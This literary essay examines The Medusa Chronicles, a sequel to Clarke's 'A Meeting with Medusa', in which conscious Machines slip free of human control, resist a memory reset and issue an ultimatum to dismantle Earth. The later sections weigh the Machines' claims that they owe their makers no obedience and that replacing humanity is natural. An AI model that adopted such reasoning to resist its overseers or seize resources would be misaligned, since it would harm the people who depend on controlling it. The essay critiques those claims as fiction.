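# The Medusa Chronicles by Stephen Baxter and Alastair Reynolds: a cyborg between humans and machines

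## Clarke's novella and the making of the sequel

*The Medusa Chronicles* is a 2016 science fiction novel by the British writers Stephen Baxter and Alastair Reynolds. It continues "A Meeting with Medusa", a 1971 novella by Arthur C. Clarke, who is best known for *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The hero of both is Howard Falcon, a cyborg whose body is part living tissue and part machine. In the novel, Falcon lives for about eight centuries. During that time, artificial beings called Machines become conscious, seek independence and displace humanity as the leading intelligence in the solar system. This machine succession is the novel's main subject, and Falcon mediates between the two sides throughout it.

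### "A Meeting with Medusa"

Clarke's story first appeared in *Playboy* in December 1971 and won the Nebula Award for best novella the following year. At its start, Falcon is captain of the *Queen Elizabeth IV*, a giant experimental airship. When it crashes, he barely survives and needs more than a year to recover. Later he campaigns for an expedition to Jupiter and makes the descent alone in a craft named *Kon-Tiki*. Jupiter's atmosphere is mostly hydrogen, the lightest gas, so a balloon of unheated gas would not float there. *Kon-Tiki* hangs from a balloon of heated hydrogen, which rises through the colder hydrogen around it as hot air rises on Earth.

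As he descends through the clouds, Falcon finds life. Tiny organisms glow in the air as plankton does in the sea. Medusae, jellyfish-like grazing animals about a mile across, drift among the clouds, and creatures shaped like manta rays, about a hundred yards wide, hunt them. When a medusa begins to take an interest in *Kon-Tiki*, Falcon fires his emergency engine and escapes to the upper atmosphere. Clarke waits until Falcon has returned to disclose that surgeons saved him after the crash by replacing much of his body with machinery. The new body gave him the quick reactions and the tolerance of Jupiter's gravity that the flight demanded, but it also cut him off from other people.

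Simon & Schuster, the American publisher, wrongly states on its page for *The Medusa Chronicles* that Falcon nearly lost his life while exploring Jupiter. A Barnes & Noble review, *The Medusa Chronicles Is Thoughtful Sci-Fi That Transcends Nostalgia*, repeats the mistake. Falcon was injured in the airship crash. The novel's opening chapter, set at the end of 2099, puts the crash twelve years earlier and the Jupiter flight only months earlier. Clarke's twist depends on this order, because Falcon could go to Jupiter only after he had acquired a machine body.

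The setting was respectable science for its day. In an essay on his website's page *The Works of Stephen Baxter*, Baxter traces how astronomers in the 1960s came to predict Earthlike temperatures and pressures in Jupiter's upper atmosphere, as well as various organic molecules. Speculation about life in the clouds followed. Baxter elsewhere credits the idea to the astronomer Carl Sagan, though Sagan and Edwin Salpeter published their detailed study in 1976, five years after the novella. Jupiter remains largely unexplored. The only probe to enter its atmosphere, from the Galileo mission in the 1990s, found much less water than scientists had expected, but it sampled a single spot.

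The sequel grew from the novella's last lines, which Reynolds and Baxter (2016) reprint in the front matter of *The Medusa Chronicles*. In them, Falcon takes pride in being "the first immortal, midway between two orders of creation". He expects to serve as an ambassador between living beings, which he calls "creatures of carbon", and the "creatures of metal who must one day supersede them". The novella ends, "Both would have need of him in the troubled centuries that lay ahead."

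Baxter recalled this passage loosely in a podcast interview, printed as Lightspeed's *Stephen Baxter* (2016), keeping the troubled centuries but dropping the word "supersede". In the original wording, Clarke treats the outcome as certain, because the creatures of metal *must* take over. The novella has no conscious machine for Falcon to be an ambassador to, and Clarke doesn't say how such beings would arise, what they would want or whether they would take over peacefully, beyond the hint in "troubled". He does leave a sequel-writer a convenient witness. Falcon is immortal, so he can see the whole process through, and since the doctors will attempt no more such operations, nobody else can take his place.

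### The collaboration

Reynolds, who was born in 1966 and left a career in astrophysics at the European Space Agency to write full time, first read the story as a boy. According to Stephen Baxter's website, he read it in 1974 as an illustrated serial in *Speed & Power*, a short-lived British magazine. In a video interview with Jean Marie Ward, he counted it among the first pieces of adult science fiction he read (Ward, in *Scientist Turned Successful SciFi Author Alastair Reynolds*). He described its close as a "slingshot ending" that leaves readers wondering what comes next. He acknowledged that some people would say the story should stop there, but said that he and Baxter were offering one possible continuation and that anyone else was free to write another.

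Baxter had closer ties to Clarke, having written four novels with him, beginning with *The Light of Other Days* in 2000, although the two met in person only once and worked mostly by email and telephone. Di Filippo (2016) pointed out in his review for the magazine *Locus*, *Paul Di Filippo reviews Stephen Baxter & Alastair Reynolds*, that Clarke had died in 2008 and could have supplied only the starting point for the sequel. Still, Baxter compared the project to "working with Clarke himself, one more time" when the publisher Gollancz (2015) announced the book.

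Baxter and Reynolds give broadly similar accounts of how the book began. They had known each other for more than twenty years when, during a nostalgic email exchange, Reynolds remarked that if they ever wrote anything together, it should be the sequel to "A Meeting with Medusa". Baxter at first took this for a throwaway joke. He remembers going back to the novella and seeing within half an hour that Falcon's own story, Jupiter and the coming conflict between humans and machines offered enough material for a novel. Reynolds remembers Baxter replying that he had only just reread it. They started at once, subject to the agreement of their agents, publishers and Clarke's estate.

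After some months of emails and phone calls, Baxter and Reynolds met for half a day at the 2014 World Science Fiction Convention in London, where they outlined a book in six parts in a hotel bar. Baxter wrote more of the early episodes, including those about the Apollo era, and Reynolds wrote more of the later ones, set farther out in the solar system. They departed from the outline where the story required. Baxter says that they at first meant to take Falcon to the stars and then decided against it. Reynolds recalls that they settled early on the solar system and kept Jupiter prominent.

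Afterwards each of them went through the text several times, rewriting the other's sections to make the transitions smoother. Baxter considers the result something between a Baxter book and a Reynolds book, though reviewers have still noticed two styles in it. Reynolds said in Barnes & Noble's *Alastair Reynolds On Sentient Squids, AI, & Writing Like an SF Grandmaster* that the aim was to respect Clarke's vision without producing a straight pastiche.

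One private joke remained after all this revision. The young Reynolds first met Baxter at a birthday party for the writer Brian Aldiss and told him he was the most inspiring writer of the previous generation. This made Baxter, then in his mid-thirties, feel about a hundred and five. In the first part of the novel, Matt Springer, the first man to land on Pluto, starts to give Falcon the same compliment in front of a camera, but an aide calls him away before he can finish.

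### An alternate space age

Clarke had people flying to Jupiter before 2100. Given the state of spaceflight in the 2010s, Baxter could see no way of getting there in time, and thought humanity would be lucky to have reached Mars. The timetable had looked reasonable in 1971, because Apollo astronauts were still landing on the Moon and planners expected a shuttle, then a space station, then a Mars mission in the 1980s or 1990s. Baxter and Reynolds kept Clarke's dates by writing an alternate history, a story set in a world whose past differs from ours from some definite point.

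The novel departs from real history when an asteroid, Icarus, threatens to strike Earth in the late 1960s. *Die Medusa Chroniken*, the German edition (Baxter and Reynolds, 2016), dates the change to Sunday 9 April 1967, when the astronaut Seth Springer learns that he will not be going to the Moon. The government has cancelled the Apollo landings, and Springer and a colleague will have the chance to save the world instead. The scene is a reconstruction that Seth's descendant Matt Springer shows to an audience in 2099. The American and Soviet space programmes join forces, and astronauts use the Saturn V rockets built for the Moon to push the asteroid off course, spending a great deal of money and losing lives. The Moon landings come later, but the public has now seen how useful rockets can be, and governments pay for a large and permanent space programme.

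This keeps alive a kind of spaceflight that was planned but never happened in our own history. In *The Spacecraft Designs of Arthur C. Clarke*, an essay for Space.com, Baxter describes rereading Clarke's *2001* series while drafting the novel and being struck by how the ships change. The ships in *2001* sum up what engineers had dreamed of before Apollo. In the 1982 sequel, written after people had learned what space travel was like, the new ship is cramped and ugly. In 2099, Falcon flies the older kind, fusion-powered vessels of the "Discovery" class, named after the ship in *2001*. By 2284 he has moved on to the faster "Goliath" class, a name from Clarke's late novels.

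Baxter also shows that Clarke worked out his figures. The spaceliner in *The Sands of Mars* (1951) fires its engines for eleven hours at a twentieth of Earth's gravity, then coasts to Mars for a hundred days. It would reach about 19 kilometres per second and, while coasting, cover roughly 1.1 times the distance from Earth to the Sun, which is a reasonable distance for the trip.

The novel's politics also follow Clarke's. He set most of his stories under a world government, which he expected to come about peacefully as global communication spread education and made people less willing to fight. Money once spent on weapons could then go to space travel and cleaning up the planet. In the novel, a single elected World Government rules Earth by 2099. A Global Weather Secretariat delivers snow on schedule, Falcon holds his rank in the World Navy, and the World President sees in the new century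 aboard a former American aircraft carrier, now a cruise ship. Her guests include an ambassador from a nation of simps, or superchimps, which are chimpanzees with enhanced intelligence. Baxter was aware that the book came out in May 2016, a month before Britain voted to leave the European Union. He still thought global institutions were necessary, provided that voters could remove the people who ran them.

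Baxter describes this world as having "very advanced spacecraft, but primitive computers comparatively", and he traces that, too, to 1971. Clarke pictured the computers of the future as large single machines with personalities, like HAL, the ship's talking computer in *2001*. He did not foresee the internet, a capable network made up of very many simple devices. Baxter and Reynolds kept to Clarke's picture and gave the machines bodies. The most advanced artificial intelligence on the President's ship is a dustbin-sized robot that serves drinks. It decides for itself which guest to approach next, and it is capable of more independent thought than the ship's main computer. The captain is content with this arrangement: "that's the way we like it, of course. With people in charge." The robot was made by a firm in Urbana, Illinois, where HAL was built.

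The choice shapes how the novel portrays artificial minds, which are individuals. Each Machine has a name, a location and a history, and Falcon can teach it, quarrel with it or lose it. A mind spread across a network would have made a poor partner for an ambassador. Advanced spaceflight also gives humans a reason to build Machines and send them far away. Jupiter has plenty of helium-3, an isotope that is very scarce on Earth and would make a relatively clean fusion fuel, but people cannot work in Jupiter's clouds. Machines can, and once there, as Baxter says, they begin to follow plans of their own.

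The novel's Machines come from Clarke's closing sentence and from HAL, and hardly at all from the computer science of the 2010s. Baxter and Reynolds did not mean them as a forecast of real technology. In 2016 Reynolds told Barnes & Noble that he found public warnings about AI somewhat overblown. He expected a true thinking machine to be many decades off, if not centuries, and wanted people to deal with nuclear weapons and climate change first.

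### Publication and contents

In April 2015 Gollancz announced the book for the following February, but the 336-page British hardback did not come out until 19 May 2016. Saga Press, an imprint of Simon & Schuster, published the 416-page American edition in June, and a German translation followed in November. Baxter and Reynolds dedicated the novel to Clarke's memory.

The contents page of the German edition lists six parts. The first is "Encounter in the Deep". The second, "Adam", is named after the first Machine to become conscious, who is mining ice at the edge of the solar system in the 2130s. The other four titles, translated from the German, are "Return to Jupiter", "The Troubled Centuries", "Envoy under a Flag of Truce" and "The Inner Jupiter". The contents page gives no years, but the first part is dated 2099, and the story passes through 2284, by which time Falcon has his Goliath-class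 ship. It spans almost eight hundred years and reaches the twenty-ninth century. Two epilogues and an afterword by Baxter and Reynolds follow the sixth part, and the German edition then reprints "A Meeting with Medusa" in full.

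## Falcon and the first conscious Machines

Throughout the novel, Falcon believes that a mind deserves respect whatever it is made of. Much of this belief comes from his own body. The first two parts, set in 2099 and the 2130s, show its origins and how he acts on it when a robot first seems to have become conscious.

### The only cyborg

By 2099 Falcon stands seven feet tall and rolls on balloon wheels. A shell of toughened alloy has replaced his chest. He still has his own face, though it has stiffened into what Joyce Embleton, the captain of the President's ship, calls a "leathery mask". He promises her he won't scare the guests by smiling too often. He breathes, and he speaks almost naturally. Some of his senses are better than human. His eyes can zoom in on an object and track it, and when the ship begins to dive he feels the deck tilt by one degree.

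Falcon's sense of touch has suffered. When Hope Dhoni slips her hand into his in the ship's observation lounge, he pulls away. Baxter and Reynolds write that he can measure the pressure, warmth and dampness of her hand, and even make out the bones, but cannot feel it in any useful sense. Dhoni is now a doctor, but she was a twenty-one-year-old trainee nurse when he came into her hospital, so badly smashed and burned that he did not look human.

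Apart from his face, little of Falcon's living tissue remains beyond his brain and part of his spine. *An Ambassador Between Man and Machine* (2016), Reactor's review of the novel, quotes a passage explaining that machinery cushions these remains and doctors restore them with neurones grown from stem cells. His mechanical parts are trivial to replace, and so little of him can age that he proves practically immortal over the decades. Having no stomach, liver or genitals also seems to make him calmer than most people. Reactor quotes the description of him as a "calm, passionate witness" to the passing centuries, but Di Filippo quotes the same phrase with "passionless", which makes better sense after a remark about calmness.

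People on the ship make a visible effort to be polite to Falcon. The captain manages not to grimace when she takes his hand. He tells her that most people ask whether he is liable to rust. When he and Matt Springer meet in front of the cameras, every one points at Springer. Even his friends talk about him as if he were equipment. Dhoni thinks he is due for an overhaul, and Geoff Webster, the official who backed his Jupiter flight, jokes about swapping his wheels for skates.

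Di Filippo explains that public opinion and legislation turned against any further merging of people with machines, which left Falcon the only cyborg. People apparently still accept a human being with some machinery added, but not one who is mostly machine. Visitors from Mars wear powered exoskeletons, without which they could not get out of bed in Earth's gravity, and the work done to save Falcon helped to improve them. Some guests at Springer's talk have neural connections that let them experience the show from the inside. Falcon, however, is mostly machine, and strangers inspect him for signs of a person. Embleton walks all the way round him before concluding that there is "still something of the human" in him.

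### Robots under control

Falcon's first robot is Adam, a golden toy he receives for his eleventh birthday. It runs a speech-recognition program and tends to give the same reply to the same prompt. If the boy mentions snow, Adam suggests making a snowman, never a snowball fight or a sledge ride. It then praises the shapeless heap he builds as a very good snowman. He realises, with some dismay, that the toy does not really think, but he loves it anyway and stands it on the windowsill so that it can see the snow. Adam points out a passing hot-air balloon, the first the boy has ever seen, and from that morning he dreams of flying.

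Falcon treats robots as company long before he has any reason to think any of them is conscious. Almost half a century later, he greets Conseil, the robot that serves drinks on the President's ship, by asking whether it is any use at making snowmen.

The other robots on board have very little freedom. Swimming robots called sea sprites, each a few metres long, tend the hull and keep off the barnacles. The ship's main computer controls the sprites, and the crew controls the computer. Falcon notices the sprites working within metres of the ballast tanks and asks about delays in the control signal. "If they're not sure, they just shut down," Embleton says, meaning to reassure him.

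Falcon has good reason to ask. The airship crash that nearly killed him twelve years earlier began when a camera platform hit turbulent air. A human operator was flying the platform by remote control from far away, and the signal delay kept the operator from reacting in time. The platform was too simple to respond by itself, and it brought down the airship.

A cleverer platform might have steadied itself, so Falcon owes his mechanical body to a machine that could not act on its own. People and simps died in this accident because a robot had too little freedom, whereas stories about artificial minds usually warn against giving them too much. The sprites' rule works for cleaning a hull, since a sprite that stops does no harm, but an aircraft in rough air cannot become safe by shutting down. Falcon says only that the most elaborate failsafes can go wrong, and moments later another camera platform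 is hovering two metres above his head.

Conseil has more independence than the sprites. Its name comes from the manservant in Jules Verne's *Twenty Thousand Leagues under the Seas*, and its first words to Falcon are "May I serve you?" It has a pleasant, almost Bostonian voice, far more human than the toy Adam's buzzing monotone. Embleton says it is an experimental model with some ability to respond to emergencies. Yet she is happy to keep it in a job that requires almost no judgement, even though it has the best judgement of any robot on board.

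A plaque on Conseil gives the name of the Urbana firm that made it, Minsky & Good, Inc. In the novel's alternate history, the firm evidently takes its name from two real scientists, Marvin Minsky and I. J. Good. Minsky was one of the founders of artificial intelligence research in the United States. Good, a British mathematician, argued in 1965 that a machine more intelligent than any human could design still better machines and leave human intelligence far behind. Both men advised Stanley Kubrick on the film *2001*. In the novel of *2001*, Clarke credits them with showing how neural networks could be generated automatically, so that engineers could grow an artificial brain much as a human brain develops. HAL, the computer that kills most of a spaceship's crew, is such a brain, and the firm's name links Conseil to it.

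### The simps as a precedent

Humans in the novel have already made intelligent servants and come to regret it. On deck, Falcon meets Ham 2057a, a simp who represents the Independent Pan Nation at the World Council. Simps used to work on space stations and in the rigging of airships, where their agility was useful. They also served drinks in little uniforms because passengers found this funny. Webster protests that the breeding programme was well intended, as a bridge between related species. Ham answers that people also made intelligent dogs and horses, which were "smart enough to know humiliation and fear", and that all of these animals are now dead.

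Ham calls his name a slave name. It was the name of the chimpanzee that NASA sent into space in 1961. Baker, a simp who died on the airship, had the same name as a monkey that flew on an American rocket in 1959. The number in a simp's name seems to be a year of birth. Baker 2079q was eight years old when the ship went down in 2087.

Falcon and some of the simps survived the crash. Doctors spent millions on saving Falcon, but the surviving simps were put to death. By 2099, simps have the legal status of "Legal Person (Non-human)", a nation of their own and a share of political power. Ham says that the simps on the airship "were people" and that simps remember every one of them by name.

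Conseil is close by as Ham tells this story and complains that people bred his kind to bring them drinks. Nobody remarks that the robot, which has been following Embleton's party with its tray, was built to do the same.

The simps are an imperfect precedent for machine rights because they are flesh and blood. Minutes later, Falcon looks into the eye of a passing whale and feels "a kinship of common biology" that he knows he could never share with a medusa. He would presumably feel even less kinship with a robot. Ham jokes that the whale is another non-human legal person. If people extend rights to animals because they recognise their own flesh, they may never extend them to a robot such as Conseil.

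Falcon's own behaviour suggests a different basis. During the crash, on his way down to the bridge to try to save the ship, he stopped to calm a frightened simp named Baker and sent him up to the observation deck, where he would have the best chance. Baker died anyway. Falcon had helped him without waiting for a court to decide what he was, and twelve years later Ham thanks Falcon for it.

Before the cruise ends, Conseil stops an attempt to kill the President. Falcon then urges people to treat the robot with common decency. Reactor quotes the novel's explanation that a hybrid like Falcon is "not so prone to see a divide between biological and artificial consciousness".

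This is weaker evidence than Falcon might like. Conseil's makers gave it emergency responses, so it could have saved the President without being aware of anything. And Falcon still thinks with a living brain, so his survival shows that a person can lose almost everything else, but not that a mind can exist without living tissue. His case is stronger if machines should be treated decently even without proof that they are conscious. Treating Conseil well would hardly burden the passengers, whereas simps died because people were sure that simps did not matter.

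### Adam stops work

More than thirty years pass before Falcon has to make a real sacrifice for this view. By then robots are mining ice far beyond the planets, in what Di Filippo identifies as the Oort Cloud, a vast shell of icy bodies around the solar system. In the Lightspeed interview, Baxter says this distant ice would be useful because making Mars more like Earth would take large amounts of water and nitrogen, which are both plentiful in the outer solar system. He adds that an operation can easily fling material from place to place once it is clear of Earth's gravity. Bringing in resources from space would also spare the Earth, which could become a kind of park.

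The mining robots have to be largely autonomous because they are too far away to be steered from Earth. A radio signal takes about four hours to reach Neptune, and the Oort Cloud lies many times farther out. A much shorter signal delay wrecked the airship. The robots can run the work themselves, with one of them, Adam, in charge.

Then an accident destroys several of the robots. The others stop mining and responding to messages or commands. Because Falcon spoke up for Conseil, the World Government sends him to find out what is wrong. When he arrives, the surviving robots seem to be mourning.

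The evidence is ambiguous. The sea sprites also stop work whenever they are unsure, and nobody takes that for grief. An engineer could reasonably see the silence at the mine as a fault, or as a failsafe triggered by an accident. Falcon has to judge from what the robots do. If they have stopped because of the ones they lost, those robots must have mattered to them as individuals, which is far more than matching a prompt to a stock reply. It also resembles what Ham said of the simps, who remember each of their dead.

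Falcon's superiors do not want such an investigation. They order him to speak a command phrase that will reset the robots and put them back to work. Reviewers describe its effect differently. Reactor likens it to a factory reset, which would erase everything the robots had learned. David M. Switzer, in a 2018 review on his website, writes that Falcon is to erase the last month of Adam's memory. Switzer's account is more specific and makes better commercial sense, because Adam would keep the experience that makes him useful. The difference may matter little to Adam. If he became conscious through the accident and its aftermath, losing that month would erase his consciousness along with his memory of the dead.

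The motive for the order is money. Switzer puts the value of the mining operation in the billions, and Reactor notes that Falcon's superiors have an interest in keeping up production. From their point of view a reset is cheap and harmless, because they would lose no equipment and the ice would start moving again. But if Adam is a person rather than equipment, the order amounts to killing him and setting his body back to work. It would then resemble the decision to destroy the simps who survived the airship, in which someone in authority also weighed a servant's life against its cost.

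Falcon refuses, saying that he "won't commit one evil to prevent another". He thereby accepts that letting the Machines go on thinking may lead to harm, and perhaps that the reset would prevent it, but he will not destroy a mind for something it has not yet done. By carrying out the reset, he would inflict certain and immediate harm, whereas other choices may still avert the future harm from conscious Machines.

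A serious objection to this reasoning is that Falcon is taking a risk on behalf of billions of people who have no say in it, based on how a few robots behaved after an accident. Judged by results, he chose badly, since Reactor traces the later war back to this moment. But the war does not settle whether he was right to refuse, because humans and Machines make many decisions of their own in the centuries between. A reset would not have been a lasting solution either. The robots would still have been clever, autonomous and far from home, and another accident could have made them conscious again, perhaps with evidence of what their owners had done the first time.

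He also takes a personal risk, because he holds a naval rank under the government whose order he is defying and needs doctors to keep his brain alive. Many people already suspect that he is no longer one of them, and now he has sided with machines against his employers. He never quite escapes this suspicion. In a later scene that Switzer quotes, a speaker who is evidently Falcon admits to "a touch too much sympathy for Machines," calls himself an ideological contaminant, and says he has become an embarrassment to his peers.

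### Father and son

After the refusal, Falcon's relationship with Adam resembles that of a father and son. Di Filippo compares them to Hank Pym and Ultron, a scientist in Marvel's comics and the robot he builds, which turns against him. The comparison suits their later conflict better than the beginning, since Falcon did not design or build Adam. He became a kind of father by declining to erase him. He has given up the one command that would have made Adam obey, so from then on he can only try to persuade him.

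The machine Adam shares his name with the toy robot Falcon had as a boy. Falcon loved the toy, which could not think and answered "Yes, Howard" even as he dragged it through the snow with its head bumping along the ground. The second Adam can disagree with him, and shows that he may be conscious when he stops doing as he is told. He and Falcon keep meeting for centuries. As Reactor points out, the novel opens with Falcon talking to one Adam and ends, some eight hundred years later, with him beside the other.

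## The conflict over Earth and the case each side makes

Falcon's refusal to reset Adam left the Machines free to decide what they wanted. The later parts of the novel show what they chose and how humans responded. Each part has a date in the American edition, so readers can follow the conflict from 2284, when the Machines are at work in Jupiter, to 2850, when Falcon goes down into the planet for the last time.

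### The Machines in Jupiter

Humans want the Machines in Jupiter to supply helium-3. In the Lightspeed interview, Baxter pictures floating factories that extract the isotope and export it to Earth. He had seen a study in which a single unmanned interstellar probe would use up all the helium-3 on Earth. The Moon has some, but miners would have to scour its entire surface to collect it. Jupiter's helium-3 is also thinly spread, but the planet is big enough to hold a great deal. Humans therefore come to depend on workers they can hardly visit, let alone supervise.

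Once at Jupiter, according to Baxter, the Machines also explore the planet's interior and make contact with the creatures that live in it. Neither aim is hostile. Jupiter has about 300 times the mass of the Earth, and physicists expect the pressure deep inside it to squeeze hydrogen into a metal. In the novel, Baxter and Reynolds suggest that metallic hydrogen might be a room-temperature superconductor or a very compact fuel. Baxter thinks mining it is a long way off, but he calls Jupiter a natural laboratory. Beings that can survive there would also have a home that humans could not take over.

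Falcon returns to Jupiter in 2284 and uncovers what Di Filippo calls "Martian skullduggery". By then humans have split into rival worlds, so the Machines face more than one opponent. According to Reactor, others exploit the peaceful medusae generations after Falcon first met them. The medusae lived in Jupiter long before humans or Machines arrived, and have a better claim to it than either.

### The Jupiter Ultimatum

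At this point the Machines issue the Jupiter Ultimatum. According to Mark Yon's review on The StoryGraph, humans have five hundred years to leave Earth, after which the Machines will dismantle the planet "for other purposes". A German reader on Goodreads writes that the Machines give the ultimatum to Falcon, who sympathizes with both sides and gets no thanks from either.

Reviewers disagree about when the Machines carry out the threat. Di Filippo puts the end of Earth in the twenty-sixth century, but the dates in the book point to 2784. The Machines issue their ultimatum in part three, set in 2284, and part four ends exactly five hundred years later. They probably kept to their deadline to the year, whereas Di Filippo's date would have them acting at least 180 years early.

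### The war for Mercury

Fighting breaks out long before the deadline. Chapter 35, which Space.com published as an excerpt, alternates between a brief war on Mercury and a speech by Margaret Soames, the fifty-sixth President of the World Government. Soames says that her ancestor Winston Churchill died more than four centuries ago. He died in 1965, so the war must come after 2365, which fits well with 2391, the year part four begins. If the war takes place then, humans still have almost four hundred years left on Earth.

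The Hermians, the human settlers of Mercury, strike first. A small fleet of Machine ships has been cruising low over Vulcanopolis and other settlements. The ships are open frames crowded with Machines and equipment. They run on the asymptotic drive, one of the exotic engines that Baxter says he and Reynolds partly stole from Clarke.

The Hermians use their mass drivers as weapons. These long rails with solar-powered electromagnets normally launch packages of raw material from the planet to customers across the solar system. The Hermians have noticed that the Machine ships tend to repeat their movements, so they launch screens of rock, dust and almost undetectable pellets into the ships' path, all at the same time. The ships fly into them, and within seconds about a tenth of the fleet is out of action. Some ships crash, leaving craters that glow briefly.

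People in Vulcanopolis cheer briefly, but the surviving ships regroup and attack the ice mines, mass drivers and solar farms. They spare only the enclosures where people live. Falcon follows the attack from a bunker under the city, where he is sheltering with Chief Administrator Borowski and other leaders. Di Filippo describes Falcon's trip as part of a "last-ditch campaign against the Machines", so Falcon isn't there as a neutral observer.

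The Machines could evidently have killed the settlers and chose not to, but their restraint has limits, because a settlement on Mercury cannot last indefinitely without ice and power. *The Medusa Chronicles* calls the attack an "investment", an old military word for a siege. Like the ultimatum, it is meant to make people leave without killing them. The Hermians fired first, but at an armed power's ships flying low over their homes. They could also say that nobody had given them five hundred years to leave, since the ultimatum, as Yon reports it, concerned only Earth.

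### The loss of Earth

Baxter says in the Lightspeed interview that Falcon watches the Machines take over the Earth and reports it coolly. But Falcon is also angry and newly determined to take them on, though he once defied his superiors to save Adam's mind.

Humanity survives but scatters into what Di Filippo calls niches around the solar system, and the World Government eventually falls. Barnes & Noble describes factions on Mars, Mercury, Saturn and elsewhere growing apart physically and culturally. No President can speak for all of them any longer, the way Soames did when she addressed the "allied worlds from Mercury to Triton".

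By 2850, sixty-six years after the loss of Earth, one faction wants revenge on the Machines and asks Falcon to act as its intermediary. The title of this part, "Peace Envoy", may be ironic. Di Filippo lists "logic viruses that spread through entanglement" among the novel's inventions but doesn't say who uses them. Entanglement is a quantum link between separated particles, and in real physics it cannot carry a message on its own, which makes these viruses one of the novel's bolder ideas. Such a virus would suit people who have lost their planet, because it attacks minds directly and doesn't require a large fleet.

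### What each side claims

The Machines deny that they are fighting a war. "And we will replace you," one of them tells Falcon, "as spring replaces winter." On this view, the Machines are humanity's natural successors. They do not hate humans or need to defeat them, and human resistance can only make the change more painful.

Adam makes a more personal case to Falcon in a speech built around lines from Milton's *Paradise Lost*. He says that humans created the Machines and "in your greed you made us too strong, too vital". Falcon then let them keep their minds when others would have destroyed them. "The consequences are certainly not our fault," Adam concludes, and quotes Milton: "Did I request thee, Maker, from my clay / To mould me Man". Milton's Adam says this to God after the Fall, and Mary Shelley put the lines on the title page of *Frankenstein*.

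The Machines have a strong argument. Humans made them for profit, sent them where no human could work, and tried to erase a mind when it became inconvenient. The Machines never agreed to serve, so it is hard to see why they should owe their makers obedience.

President Soames answers by invoking Churchill. Her family name is the married name of his daughter Mary, who served in the Second World War and accompanied him as an aide to summits with the Allied leaders. Soames hopes Churchill would be proud to see a descendant become "democratically elected President of a unified world", and she calls the moment as dangerous "for all mankind and for our ideals" as his darkest hour. She also addresses the broadcast to the Machines, naming their assemblies at Mercury, Jupiter, the asteroids and the Kuipers, the icy bodies beyond Neptune, and so treats them as an enemy that can listen to reasons.

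Humans in Thera Springer's time have a great deal to lose. Reactor quotes Springer, a representative of the World Government, describing the world state as "a dream thousands of years old" and close to a utopia, apart from "the bad dreams from the sky", meaning the Machines. Baxter makes the democratic argument in his interview, where he criticises H. G. Wells for having once wanted a scientific elite to run the world and cites Churchill's remark that democracy is the worst system of government except for all the others. The same argument applies to the Machines, which may be cleverer than any human government but which nobody on Earth can vote out.

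Falcon has long held that neither side needs to destroy the other. Barnes & Noble traces his decisions to his respect for any sentient being's right to decide for itself, a principle that counts against both the reset and the ultimatum. People always fear "what they can't understand", according to a line Reactor quotes from the novel, but Falcon has known Adam for centuries and understands him better than anyone else does. He also knows from his own body that living tissue and machinery can work together. But he has nothing to bargain with, so he can carry messages between the two sides but cannot make either keep a promise.

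### A reading of the dispute

Baxter and Reynolds do not say which side is right, so any verdict on these arguments is an interpretation of the novel. The comparison with the seasons is the easiest to fault. Winter returns every year, whereas the Machines mean to replace humans permanently. The seasons also change without anyone deciding that they should, but the Machines chose to issue an ultimatum, with terms and a date, and could withdraw it.

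Adam's own speech also undermines the idea of a natural law. He attributes the Machines' rise to decisions, such as the greed of their makers and Falcon's refusal to carry out the reset, but speaks of the Machines' own actions only as "consequences". If humans are to blame for their choices, so are Machines. A few lines after the ones quoted, Milton's Adam imagines his own son making the same complaint to him and realises that he would not accept it as an excuse. Falcon, whom the Machines once called "Father", could answer the Machine Adam in the same way.

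A defender of the Machines could reply that individual choices affect only the timing, because minds that don't age, can live almost anywhere and can improve themselves will eventually overtake humans. This is plausible, and Clarke assumed it when he wrote that the creatures of metal "must" supersede those of carbon. But it shows only that Machines would become the leading intelligence, which they could have done from Jupiter while leaving the Earth alone.

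The novel's structure supports this objection. Five interludes, set between April 1967 and June 1968, tell how astronauts pushed the asteroid Icarus off its course. An asteroid strike really is an impersonal natural event, and people prevented it. This gives readers reason to be suspicious when a Machine tells Falcon that humanity's replacement is as natural as spring.

Humans and the Machines compete directly for resources on Mercury, where both can use the sunlight and metal, but hardly at all in Jupiter, where humans cannot live. Earth is the strangest target because the Machines want it as raw material, which they could find elsewhere, while humans have no other living world. Baxter says that supporting a biosphere is what Earth is really good at. Taking Earth apart against its own gravity would require roughly as much energy as the Sun gives off in a week, more than a hundred times what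 Mercury would require.

Humans could perhaps find living space elsewhere. One character proposes enclosing Saturn in a shell that people could walk on. Baxter got the idea from Saturn's gravity, which is about the same as Earth's, and he considers the shell relatively plausible for a structure of that size. Its surface would be more than eighty times as large as Earth's, but the builders would have to supply every forest and ocean.

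Abundant resources would not guarantee peace either. If the Machines used up one Earth's worth of material over some period, and their needs grew by 1 per cent a year, within six centuries they would need a Jupiter's worth over the same length of time. Barnes & Noble report that the Machines see humans only in terms of the resources they use. At that rate of growth, the Machines would eventually want whatever humans had. Coexistence would last only if both Machines and humans limited themselves.

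The five centuries' notice counts in the Machines' favour because it gives families time to plan and lets people leave Earth alive. Humans gave no such warning to the simps they put to death after the airship crash. Even with the novel's advanced medicine, hardly anyone who hears the ultimatum will still be on Earth when it takes effect.

But giving long notice does not give the Machines a right to the planet. A modern state that takes someone's land normally has to give notice, show a public purpose, hear objections and pay compensation. The Machines only give notice, and "for other purposes" hardly explains why they want Earth. Earth is also home to the simps, who never built a Machine, and to whales, which cannot move to Saturn however much notice they get.

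The Machines also lose little by waiting. Adam tells Falcon that light takes thirty thousand years to travel from the centre of the Sun to its surface, so the sunlight on his face dates from the time of the Cro-Magnons. To someone who thinks on that scale, five hundred years is a short delay. For humans it is long enough to live in dread for generations and to prepare for war. The Hermians attack after about a century.

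### Into Jupiter

Falcon's first flight, in *Kon-Tiki*, stayed near the top of Jupiter's atmosphere, floating 37 miles above the main cloud deck and then descending to the cloud tops (Lunan, 2023, *The Orkney News*). In part six, "Jupiter Within", Falcon goes much deeper. Baxter says he and Reynolds put nothing there that physical law or observation rules out, though he admits very little is known about the interior.

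Reactor's review describes a hallucinatory journey in which Falcon encounters a school of medusae and a man and a Machine meet for the last time. The Machine is Adam, who has changed a good deal over the centuries. Another reviewer, on The StoryGraph, says that the human characters become less human as the story goes on and Adam becomes more human. If so, both sides have been moving towards the position between human and machine that Falcon has occupied alone since his accident.

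Maxim Jakubowski, reviewing the novel for the bookselling site LoveReading, writes that Falcon evolves "into a new consciousness with benevolent effect". On the same site, Simon Spanton mentions meetings with "alien intelligences within Jupiter". Spanton may simply mean the medusae, but Barnes & Noble also reports hints of a more powerful intelligence farther out in space. If there is one, the Machines are not the final stage of history either, and their talk of spring replacing winter applies to them too.

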